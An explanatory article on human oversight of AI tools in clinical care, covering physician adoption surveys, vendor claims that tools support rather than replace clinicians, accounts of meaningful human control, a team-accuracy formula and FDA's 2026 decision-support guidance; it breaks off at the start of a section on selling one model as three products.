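# Meaningful human involvement in AI-assisted clinical care

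## What are these tools, and what does "not meant to replace clinicians" claim?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software trained on large amounts of data to do some of the work of medicine. It reads scans, drafts notes, answers medical questions and suggests treatments. Many of the newer tools run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model that produces text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies that sell these tools commonly say the tools support clinicians and do not replace them, and doctors' associations ask for the same. But how much control patients and clinicians keep in practice depends on who acts on the software's output and whether that person has the time and knowledge to reject it.

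### AI in one consultation

A hypothetical 61-year-old man has been short of breath for a month. Before booking an appointment, he asks ChatGPT about it, which explains an old blood result and suggests questions for the doctor. The doctor's phone runs an ambient scribe, a tool that listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note. She scans his heart with a portable ultrasound machine, whose software proposes a diagnosis of heart failure. She then types the case into a clinical decision support tool (any software that gives a clinician or patient information or recommendations about a particular person's care), which suggests a drug. The drug is expensive, so the insurer must agree beforehand to pay for it, a step that US insurers call prior authorisation. The clinic's software drafts the request and the insurer's software reviews it.

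Each of these tools has a vendor, the company that develops or sells it. Most also have a deployer, the hospital, clinic or insurer that puts it into use. Here the clinic bought the scribe and the ultrasound machine, and the insurer runs the review software. The chatbot has no deployer, because the patient opened the account himself. The doctor may also have signed up for her decision support herself. According to its help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, OpenAI offers a free version of ChatGPT to any US physician, nurse practitioner, physician assistant or pharmacist who can prove they are licensed, and a separate product to organisations that want central controls. A doctor who signs up alone may be using a tool that nobody at her hospital has examined.

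Who decides depends on the tool. The patient alone decides what to do with the chatbot's answer, including whether to see a doctor. The doctor decides what goes into the record, how to read the ultrasound and which drug to propose, and the patient decides whether to take it. The insurer decides whether to pay, and neither the doctor nor the patient takes part in that decision.

*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a summit convened by the medical journal JAMA, sorts the field in a similar way. It separates clinical tools, such as image analysis and sepsis alerts, from tools sold directly to consumers and tools for business operations such as billing and scheduling. Scribes fall into a hybrid group because the same recording can yield a note, a bill and a list of possible diagnoses. The categories therefore overlap, and a scribe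 that proposes a diagnosis is providing decision support even if the clinic bought it for another purpose.

Image analysis tools are the most established. When Angus and colleagues wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 1,200 AI tools as medical devices, most of them for imaging, and about 90% of US health systems had adopted some AI for imaging. Hospitals adopted other clinical tools more slowly. The summit report suggests this was mainly because they doubted the tools were worth the cost of training, maintenance and monitoring.

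### How many clinicians use them

Individual clinicians have taken up AI faster than hospitals have. The *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), from the American Medical Association (AMA), the main association of US doctors, found that 72% of physicians picked at least one use from a list of 17, nearly double the 38% of 2023 ("augmented intelligence" is the AMA's preferred name for AI). The AMA's announcement, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reports that 81% use AI in their practices, more than double the 2023 figure. The survey labels that 81% "any awareness or use", and it includes 9% who were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered. The 2023 questionnaire had no option for the uncertain, so the fair comparison is 38% with 72%.

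The 72% of physicians counted as users includes anyone who ticked at least one item, and the items differ a great deal in what they hand over to the software. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Thirty per cent used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% used it for billing codes or visit notes, and 18% for translation. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. The 1,342 physicians who answered this question in January and February 2026 reported their own use, and the AMA did not check what their employers had installed.

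Estimates of use vary with the question asked. Doximity, an online network for physicians, found that use in clinical practice rose from 47% of physicians in spring 2025 to 63% the following winter. Its 2026 pay report put daily or weekly use, clinical or administrative, at 66%, according to Becker's ASC Review's *The uneasy truce between physicians and AI in 2026*. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November more than half of the physicians in another Doximity survey said they used AI every day, increasingly for clinical questions as well as paperwork. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 52% of doctors and 44% of nurses use generative AI daily. Doximity and Wolters Kluwer both sell AI products, and clinicians who like AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it.

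Usage logs avoid the problem of self-report. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital studied how 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions with AI. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that the platform's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that clinicians sent it 270 million queries over that time. About 52% of queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 14% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about topics outside their specialty, where they are least equipped to notice a wrong answer. The logs cover only one platform and don't show what clinicians did with the answers.

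### In the loop and on the loop

Vendors and regulators describe the human role with a few stock terms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect. The scribe in the consultation works this way, because its note isn't final until the doctor signs it. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. In the AMA's survey, 19% of physicians used AI to draft replies to patient messages, and they are in the loop as long as they approve each reply. If a clinic let the software send routine replies while a nurse monitored them, the nurse would be on the loop.

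Some products perform their task without a clinician. Angus and colleagues list software for autonomous screening of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The software gives a result from a photograph of the eye without a specialist reading the image.

Having a person approve every output protects the patient only if that person checks the output carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. The doctor in the example would show this bias if seeing "heart failure" on the ultrasound screen led her to pass over signs of a blood clot in the lung that she would otherwise have followed up.

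The last term, intended use, is the purpose a vendor states for its product, and it largely determines how regulators treat that product. Microsoft, for instance, restricts Dragon Copilot, its ambient scribe, to qualified members of a patient's care team who have been trained on the tool, and to encounters between one staff member and one patient. Users may have purposes in mind other than the one the vendor states.

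### The wording of the statements

OpenAI announced a health service for the general public in January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says the service "is designed to support, not replace, medical care" and is not for diagnosis or treatment. The same announcement says the service offers help with understanding recent test results and advice on diet and exercise. The company has since renamed the service and opened it to users across the United States, and its current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, keeps the wording almost unchanged. By July, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

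Vendors of tools for professionals make similar statements. Microsoft describes Dragon Copilot as "designed to augment, never replace, clinical expertise", and Medscape, a medical information site, calls its AI a support tool, not a replacement for the user's expertise. OpenAI says its consumer service doesn't replace medical care and its version for clinicians doesn't replace professional judgment. A tool can replace one of these and not another. The retinopathy software, for example, replaces a specialist's judgment on one photograph but leaves the rest of the patient's medical care unchanged.

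The AMA, which doesn't sell these tools, demands that AI not replace clinicians. In June 2026 its House of Delegates, which sets the association's policy, adopted the principle that AI should serve as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". The AMA also opposes insurers using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of physician review when they decide on coverage. Because it represents physicians, it has a professional stake in whether AI replaces them, as well as a concern for patients.

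### Five claims in one sentence

"Supports, does not replace" can be a claim about what the vendor designed the product for, how people should use it, who is responsible for harm, jobs, or who decides. Any of these claims can be true while another is false.

The design claim describes the vendor's purpose, and users may do something else even if the vendor is sincere. OpenEvidence said in its June 2025 terms of use that its services are "in no way intended to serve as a diagnostic service or platform". If the 14% share from the Harvard study holds across all 270 million queries, clinicians have asked it some 37 million questions about diagnosis. The company could fairly reply that a doctor who asks about a diagnosis still makes the diagnosis herself, but that is a claim about who decides, which the product's design cannot establish.

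Claims about proper use are instructions. Microsoft requires the clinician to review and validate everything Dragon Copilot generates before it enters the record, and OpenAI tells clinicians to verify information independently "as appropriate", which lets them decide how much to check. Marketing can discourage this checking. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, OpenAI reported at the April 2026 launch that physicians had rated 99.6% of the tool's test responses safe and accurate, and that on 355 examples the tool had cited the right sources more often than human physicians did. The next sentence of the launch post said that the tool does not replace their judgment. These statements are consistent, but a busy doctor who believes the numbers has a good reason not to check the tool's output.

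The vendors are most explicit about who is responsible for harm. OpenAI tells clinicians on its help page that they "remain responsible for all care decisions". EBSCO's *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health, DynaMed Decisions*, which cover a widely used clinical reference, make the user responsible for all decisions made and advice given, and OpenEvidence makes the user solely responsible for evaluating what the service provides. Whether a court or regulator would give such terms their full effect is a legal question, but in practice they can assign all of the blame to a doctor who had very little control and almost no chance of spotting the error.

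None of the vendors' statements quoted here promises that clinicians will keep their jobs, though many readers will take "not replace" that way. A vendor could hardly keep such a promise, since hospitals and clinics do the hiring. If a clinic employed half as many doctors and had each one sign off twice as many AI-drafted treatment plans, a human would still approve every plan and the product would still work as its vendor designed it. The available surveys record opinions on this, not effects on employment. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reports that physicians in Doximity's pay report were divided on whether AI is changing their role and on how much it should count in hiring and pay, and that some wanted higher pay if AI makes them more efficient.

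Who decides is the hardest of the five to check from outside. In the example, the doctor signs the note, confirms the diagnosis and prescribes the drug, so on paper she makes every clinical decision. If she would have signed whatever the software proposed, the software effectively decided, but the paperwork would look the same. Even when a doctor makes up her own mind, an insurer can override her decision afterwards by refusing to pay. In June, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked for "meaningful physician oversight" in both clinical care and insurance decisions. The association's policy sets some conditions for this oversight. Physicians should get information from decision support that they can understand and evaluate, and insurers should disclose the logic and data behind a refusal and have a physician with the right expertise review it.

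## What makes a person's involvement meaningful?

A doctor who signs whatever her software proposes is in the loop but controls very little. She lacks meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its results be traceable to people who understood and could change them. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted humans to stay in control of decisions to kill, but they had no detailed account of what that required of commanders or engineers. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed an account that they meant to cover other fields too, including healthcare.

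Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person's presence is not enough. Someone whose only task is to press a button when a light goes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to influence much. Someone with more influence may still misjudge what the system can do. Both are forms of nominal oversight, in which a person formally approves the output but has little chance of changing it when it is wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that blaming such a person afterwards may be unfair, and that courts may find it hard to do.

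### Tracking: does the system respond to the right things?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition, tracking, is that the system respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. So a system must be right, and it must also be one that would have given a different answer if the facts had been different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by checking for snow in the background. It sorted new pictures without error, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

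The portable ultrasound machine from the earlier consultation can illustrate a pass and a failure, with invented details. Suppose the software measures how strongly the heart contracts, so a healthy heart would get a different result from an unhealthy one on any machine in any room. Suppose too that the clinic has set the software to flag borderline hearts because it worries most about missing treatable disease, and that the software would flag fewer if the clinic changed its priorities. This software tracks both the patient's condition and the clinicians' reasons.

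Suppose the vendor trained the software at a hospital where staff used portable machines only for patients too ill to leave their beds. The software may have learned to associate the grainier images from these machines with heart failure. It would score well at that hospital, but in the doctor's clinic, where every scan comes from a portable machine, it would report heart failure in healthy people.

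Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, but it doesn't settle whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. An insurer's review software that strictly applies a miserly coverage rule responds closely to the reasons of the people who wrote the rule. Whether it meets the tracking condition depends on whether the relevant reasons are theirs or the doctor's and patient's, and no technical test can decide that.

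### Tracing: does anyone understand it and answer for it?

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of acting responsibly at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

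For human involvement to be meaningful, at least one person must both know the tool's limits and accept responsibility for its results. A clinic would meet this condition if the physician in charge of imaging had tried the ultrasound software on the clinic's own patients, found it unreliable when the heartbeat was irregular, told colleagues not to use it in those cases and accepted responsibility for its use. She wouldn't need to follow the software's calculations. Even if everyone meant well, the clinic would fail if the vendor's engineers knew about the problem but assumed that doctors would catch the errors, while the doctor knew that the diagnosis was her responsibility but had never heard of the problem and trusted the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between knowledge and responsibility among programmers and military commanders.

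Vendors can create this gap by making clinicians responsible for every decision without telling them where the product fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that designers have a duty not to make it unduly difficult for users to check where a product fails.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. The software that screens for diabetic eye disease on its own could meet both if the clinic used it only with the kinds of patients and cameras it had been tested on, and a named physician understood its limits and took responsibility for it. A doctor who approves forty AI-drafted notes at the end of a shift might not meet either condition.

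Writers on healthcare began using the phrase "meaningful human control" before they had agreed what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) reviewed 42 health-related publications from 2016 to 2021 that used the phrase. Twenty-eight gave it only one or two paragraphs, and eight mentioned tracking or tracing. The reviewers also coded passages for who exercises control, marking clinicians 25 times and patients five times. They warn of a "labelling gap", in which an institution justifies a system by saying it is under meaningful human control, without asking whether it is right to use it in that setting.

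### Must a moral agent decide?

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, offer a version written for medicine. It rests on the work of Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher, who held that medicine has a purpose of its own, the good of the sick person, and that clinicians publicly commit themselves to it. In Pellegrino's account, a clinician has to answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. The argument runs roughly as follows:

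1. A clinical judgement is complete only when it settles what should be done for this particular patient.
2. Settling that means fitting the evidence to the patient's values and circumstances, which takes practical wisdom as well as calculation.
3. Whoever settles it must be able to bear responsibility for it. Only a moral agent can do so, meaning someone who understands moral norms, acts consciously and assumes responsibility.
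4. AI systems do none of these things.
5. A clinician must therefore decide what should be done, however much the software contributes to the diagnosis and the list of options.
6. Clinicians can do this only where institutions leave them room to deliberate, so institutions must secure that room.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, that only a moral agent can decide what should be done for a patient. "Decide" can mean two things. If it means answering for a choice, the premise is plausible, since nobody can discipline software or expect it to make amends. But it shows only that some person must answer for the decision. An implanted defibrillator shocks a heart out of a dangerous rhythm within seconds, without anyone approving the shock, and few people would say that this wrongs the patient. The cardiologist and the patient agreed to the arrangement beforehand, so the decision traces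 back to them.

"Decide" can also mean arriving at the right choice. In that sense, the premise is a claim about ability and needs evidence. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that AI cannot recognise when a standard protocol should give way to a patient's dignity, and that larger datasets will not change this. Researchers could test part of that claim, for example by asking patients whether a clinician's recommendations or an LLM's fit their priorities better, without telling them which is which. If the LLM's recommendations fit better, its lack of consciousness would not make them any worse for the patient. Patients might still want to be cared for by someone who can understand suffering, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues put great weight on that relationship. This is a reason to have a clinician present, but it doesn't show that she needs a veto.

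The premise also applies to the patient, who is a moral agent too and knows more about his own values than the clinician does. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want the choice to come from a dialogue between the two. But they also say that a patient's right to consent to treatment should not let him limit which diagnostic or decision-support tools the clinician chooses. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues instead that patients should be able to decline AI involvement where law and clinical circumstances allow.

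Omeljančiuk and colleagues answer some objections. One is that clinicians make mistakes too, from fatigue and bias. They reply that these same weaknesses lead clinicians to rely too much on the software. Another is that medical teams already share responsibility. They reply that a colleague can explain her part in a decision, which an opaque model often can't. And where evidence shows that a tool reduces errors, they say clinicians have a duty to consult it, but not to defer to it. This last reply works well for choosing a drug, where the patient's priorities matter. It is weaker for deciding whether a scan shows heart failure, because that question has a correct answer and a clinician who keeps overruling a more accurate tool may be adding errors.

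They draw five requirements from the argument. Clinical judgement takes priority, so a clinician may set aside any AI output. Workflows must not force clinicians to accept an output. A radiology system breaks this rule if it moves on automatically when the radiologist accepts a finding but requires a written justification when she disagrees. Clinicians need to know how a tool performed in testing, how it typically fails and which population's data trained it. For an AI scribe, they also need to know what it may have left out. Patients should know when AI contributed to their care. Finally, clinicians choose which of the available tools to use for a patient, while the institution decides which tools to buy.

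Most of these requirements hold whether or not software could ever be a moral agent, which is disputed. For example, a clinician's review does no good unless she can reject a wrong output.

### Four loops

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for people who work with health data and computing, considers more than the clinician's role. Its *Proposed Policy Positions*, drafted for a policy forum, divide the idea of a "human in the loop" into four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help shape and refine the tool. In the clinical loop, at the point of care, someone prompts the tool, reads the output and accepts, modifies or overrides it. The governance loop covers who approves a tool, for which setting and on what evidence. In the learning loop, people monitor the tool after launch, look for drift (a change in performance over time) and take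 responsibility for updates.

The invented flaw in the ultrasound software shows why the division matters. Designers could find it by testing on patients with irregular heartbeats, a hospital committee could find it before approving the purchase, and whoever monitors the results could find it later. The doctor has the worst chance of finding it, because she has one scan in front of her and an error rate shows up only over many patients. AMIA similarly says that "clinician checks output" is not enough, given how little information a clinician has in a single encounter.

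AMIA is less consistent about risk. It wants the strictest regulatory scrutiny for autonomous systems and notes that people generally see tools with a clinician in the loop as lower risk. But if the clinician's review is nominal, the tool is hardly safer than an autonomous one, and it would get less scrutiny.

### What the reviewer needs

Oversight by an individual clinician matters most when the software is wrong. She changes the outcome only if she notices the error and acts on it. To notice it, she needs information, competence, time and her own judgement to compare with the output. To act on it, she needs the authority to reject the output without being penalised. If any of these is missing, she will tend to miss errors or let them stand, even though she approves every case.

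Others have proposed similar conditions. In a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen say that meaningful oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to inspect the underlying clinical information and to proceed safely when the system is unavailable.

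Information means that the doctor knows what the tool is for and where it fails, and can see the scan as well as the tool's conclusion. AMIA suggests giving the tool something like a drug label, with indications and contraindications. Competence means that the doctor could read the scan without the tool. A day with the software switched off would be a fair test. Her competence is most doubtful outside her own specialty.

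A clinic that promises doctors time to review each AI output can easily reduce that time by giving them more outputs to approve, without changing its written policy.

Authority means that a person's refusal takes effect. The doctor in the example can reject the ultrasound's diagnosis but has no authority over the insurer's software. A nurse may have permission to cancel an automated order but be too late to stop it, which is presumably why the commentary lists practical ability separately.

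The penalty for overriding an AI output can be as small as extra clicks or a lower productivity score. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want institutions to protect clinicians from audit pressure and lower performance metrics when they have good reasons to depart from an output. They point out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let a person override them, but that a hospital may still penalize clinicians for doing so. Hospitals have good reason to review overrides, since some will be mistaken. They could also review a sample of acceptances, so that clinicians can't avoid questions just by agreeing with the software.

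A clinician's judgement is independent if she forms it before she sees the output, or from evidence other than the output. With an ambient scribe, that evidence is mostly her memory of the consultation, so she should check the note soon afterwards. Independence helps less when she and the software make the same mistake. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite work by Rosenbacke and colleagues in which clinicians tended to accept an AI output uncritically when it matched their first opinion, even if both were wrong.

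An outsider could check several of these conditions from documents. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* asks institutions to define who reviews AI-mediated decisions, when they do it, what information they have, what power they have to reverse the decisions, and how the review is documented. If a hospital can't give those details for a tool, its oversight of that tool is probably nominal.

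### Can clinicians be expected to do this?

Van Voorst, an anthropologist at the University of Amsterdam, thinks such demands are unrealistic. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (van Voorst, 2024) draws on roundtables that included 121 doctors and nurses who work with algorithms, and gives four reasons.

Software influences the judgement of the people who are supposed to check it, because they tend to trust computers too much or, after many false alarms, ignore them. Doctors and nurses are trained in medicine, and a few short courses will not teach them to verify an algorithm. A professor of cardiology told van Voorst that many staff attend such training to tick a box while thinking about their next patient. Staff also have little time for checking, partly because everyone expects AI to speed up the work. Van Voorst cites a study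 in which judges were supposed to read each case file and compare their own conclusion with the AI's, but under time pressure often followed the AI without reviewing the file separately. Experienced doctors can compare the software's answer with their own intuition, but younger ones may get less practice at diagnosing without the software.

One reply is that no single person has to do all of this. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides the work among developers, healthcare organisations and clinicians. Developers define the intended use, document limitations and validate updates. Healthcare organisations test the tool locally, train staff, monitor results and respond to incidents. Clinicians interpret the output for each patient. Tracing allows this division, since the person who understands the system need not be the one treating the patient.

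Knowing how a tool works is also different from knowing when it works. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* describes London's position that clinical decisions do not always rest on a full causal explanation, and that reliable performance across different conditions can sometimes matter more than transparency. Van Voorst largely agrees and prefers rigorous validation to explanations of individual outputs, which current methods cannot reliably provide. Clinicians therefore need not understand the algorithm, but they can still insist that someone tell them when not to trust it.

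The objection about time is harder to answer. A hospital can discover that the ultrasound software errs with irregular heartbeats, but only someone in the room can notice that this patient also has a swollen calf, a possible sign of a clot, and that takes a few minutes. Sharing control also carries a risk, because each party may assume that another is checking. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) includes legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that current oversight already relies too heavily on individual clinicians. If hospitals and vendors take over part of that work, someone still has to be named as responsible for each part.

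### Does the review improve accuracy?

For tasks with a known right answer, a hospital can measure whether review helps. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. The acceptance rate *r* is the share of cases with correct AI advice in which the clinician's final decision is correct. The correction rate *c* is the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which her final decision is nevertheless correct. Then

team accuracy = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*c*

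Suppose that *a* = 0.90, *r* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.30. In 1,000 cases, the AI is right 900 times, and the clinician ends up right in 855 of those and wrong in 45. The AI is wrong 100 times, and she corrects 30 of its errors. Together they are right in 885 cases, an accuracy of 0.885, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone.

Review improves on the AI only if the clinician corrects more errors than she introduces, so (1 − *a*)·*c* must exceed *a*·(1 − *r*). In the example, *c* would have to be above 0.45. The threshold rises quickly as the AI improves:

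| AI accuracy | Correction rate needed if *r* = 0.95 | Correction rate needed if *r* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | impossible | 0.99 |

Telling clinicians to be more sceptical can therefore backfire. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a drop of one percentage point in *r* cancels a gain of nine points in *c*. Getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones does help.

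A hospital should also compare the team with the clinician working alone. If the doctor in the example would be right in 80% of cases without the software, the software has improved her work even though her review has made the software's results less accurate. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI, although such tests do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

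To estimate *r* and *c*, researchers have to score the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this outside medicine, using 122 low-confidence questions, 46 of which the AI had answered correctly. Showing people the AI's two likeliest answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines acceptance more narrowly, counting only cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI. That isolates the influence of the advice, but the result can't be used as *r* because *r* also includes clinicians who were right from the start.

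### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all errors as equally serious. The clinician in the example introduces 45 errors and corrects 30. If each of the 45 leads to a repeat scan and each of the 30 would have been a missed blood clot, her review is well worth having. Her review prevents as much harm as it causes when an error she corrects would have done one and a half times as much harm as one she introduces.

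Software can also have high average accuracy and still miss the cases that matter most, as Gitau (2026) shows in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*. Doctors diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, partly from the share of plasma cells in the bone marrow, and these may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells on a slide. Software can score well by classifying the common cells correctly while missing many plasma cells. Experts also disagree about borderline cells, so a score of 94% means the software matched a particular set of labels 94% of the time. The values of *a*, *r* and *c* all depend on whose labels the hospital uses.

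Many treatment decisions have no answer key. The man with heart failure might turn down a drug that makes him too dizzy to work, even though it would lengthen his life a little. If an answer key lists the drug as correct, a doctor who respects his choice lowers the team's score.

The formula also does not measure accountability. Two clinics could both score 0.885 even if one has a named physician who monitors the software and can tell an injured patient what went wrong, and the other has nobody who can explain it. Only the first clinic satisfies the tracing condition, regardless of which one a court would hold liable.

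## What does the statement do in law and regulation?

In the United States, a vendor's statement that its software supports clinicians helps determine whether anyone outside the company reviews the software before it is used in patient care. The FDA classifies software largely by its intended use, so two companies could sell the same model and have to give the agency very different evidence.

### From stated purpose to medical device

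US law defines a medical device partly by whether it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. FDA staff infer that intent from what the vendor says and does. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the agency's policy on low-risk lifestyle products, a product can lose its lifestyle status because of its label, advertising, user interface or functions. A disclaimer is therefore only part of the evidence, and an app that tells users they have an irregular heart rhythm doesn't become a lifestyle product just by ruling out diagnosis in its terms of use.

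Software with a medical purpose can still avoid regulation in two ways. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a device. FDA can also use "enforcement discretion", meaning it regards the software as a device but does not intend to enforce the requirements.

If neither applies, the vendor must register the product, run a quality-management system and report malfunctions and serious injuries. The vendor usually also needs FDA's permission to sell the product. Most get it by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk needs a fuller review, and the riskiest devices need approval based on evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials.

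### The four criteria for decision support

Decision support falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance isn't binding, but vendors take it into account when planning.

**Inputs.** The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. The ultrasound software in the earlier consultation does not meet this criterion, so it is a device however its vendor describes it. FDA counts a single blood glucose result as information, but it counts a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, or five consecutive heartbeat intervals, as a pattern.

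The software must work with medical information about the patient, such as symptoms or a discharge summary, or with general medical information, such as clinical guidelines. A radiologist's written report qualifies, but the scan itself does not.

FDA reads the criterion on recommendations to a professional as covering software that may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision but that the vendor does not intend to "replace or direct" the professional's judgement. The statement "supports, does not replace" nearly restates that test. A list of treatment options meets the criterion, even if it is ranked, but a specific diagnosis or directive does not. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers also fails, because they are not health professionals. OpenAI could therefore not rely on this exemption for its consumer health service, whatever it says about supporting medical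 care, although FDA leaves some patient software alone under other policies.

**Independent review.** The vendor must intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. This is the criterion closest to meaningful involvement, and FDA recommends that vendors meet it by giving her:

- the product's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
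- the information the software needs and how to obtain it;
- a plain-language account of how the vendor developed and validated the algorithm, including the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
- the relevant facts about the patient in front of her, including anything missing or unexpected in the input.

FDA's examples show how much this can require. In one, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its vendor trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. Although the label gives the software's purpose, users, patients and overall performance, FDA would still treat it as a device because the clinician can't tell which information it took from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the result. In another, software ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. FDA would also treat this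 software as a device, because the clinician can't open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

Software that supports urgent decisions also fails this criterion. FDA reasons that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it uses only ordinary information from the patient's record.

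The software in the heart failure case could be exempt or could count as a device. FDA's examples of exempt software include software that uses disease stage and clinical guidelines to offer treatment options for heart failure, if the clinician can review the basis for those options. The software that suggests a drug to the doctor might qualify. But software that uses daily heart rate and oxygen readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care is a device.

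### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA issued new versions of both guidance documents on 6 January 2026 and corrected the decision support one on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compared the new texts with the old ones for a law firm's blog. They note that FDA had not asked for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

The largest change concerns software that gives a single answer. FDA's 2022 guidance classed software as a device if it gave one specific output instead of a list of options. FDA still says such software fails the criterion on recommendations, but it now intends to exercise enforcement discretion if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. In one of its examples, a tool gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, and a professional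 reviews, revises and finalises that diagnosis.

FDA doesn't explain who decides whether only one option is appropriate. In practice, the software will often make that decision by leaving out the others. A doctor who sees only "heart failure" gets no reminder to consider a clot in the lung, and an omission like this is the kind of error she most needs to catch. But a list padded with implausible diagnoses would take longer to read, and she might learn to ignore everything below the first line.

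FDA treated risk scores similarly. In 2022 it regarded any score for a specific disease as a device output. It now says it would exercise enforcement discretion for, for example, a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The same tool would need oversight if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, or if it used genetic data with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA does not specify the cutoff between 24 hours and "future".

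FDA also relaxed its disclosure expectations for vendors, who may now summarise their general approach "at a level of detail appropriate for the intended user". It wants them to put the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the reader. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, since the 2022 expectations seemed almost impossible to meet. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, still warns that the more the software is a "black box" to clinicians, the more likely FDA is to consider it a device.

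The passage on automation bias moved from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review. This changed little, because software for time-critical decisions would have failed under either criterion. National Law Review cautions that FDA could regard many healthcare settings as time-critical, so vendors of tools for those settings still face a higher risk of regulation.

The wellness guidance changed more for consumers. FDA had warned WHOOP, a maker of fitness wristbands, that a blood pressure reading was inherently tied to diagnosing disease. Now a non-invasive wristband may report blood pressure as a wellness product if the vendor has validated the values and makes no medical claim. The product may suggest that seeing a professional could help, but may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will learn that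 they should see a doctor but not why.

FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software a day after issuing the two documents, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

### One model, three products

Suppose a vendor has a model that takes a person's age, weight, smoking history, symptoms and blood pressure, and writes a few paragraphs about their heart. The vendor could sell it in three ways.

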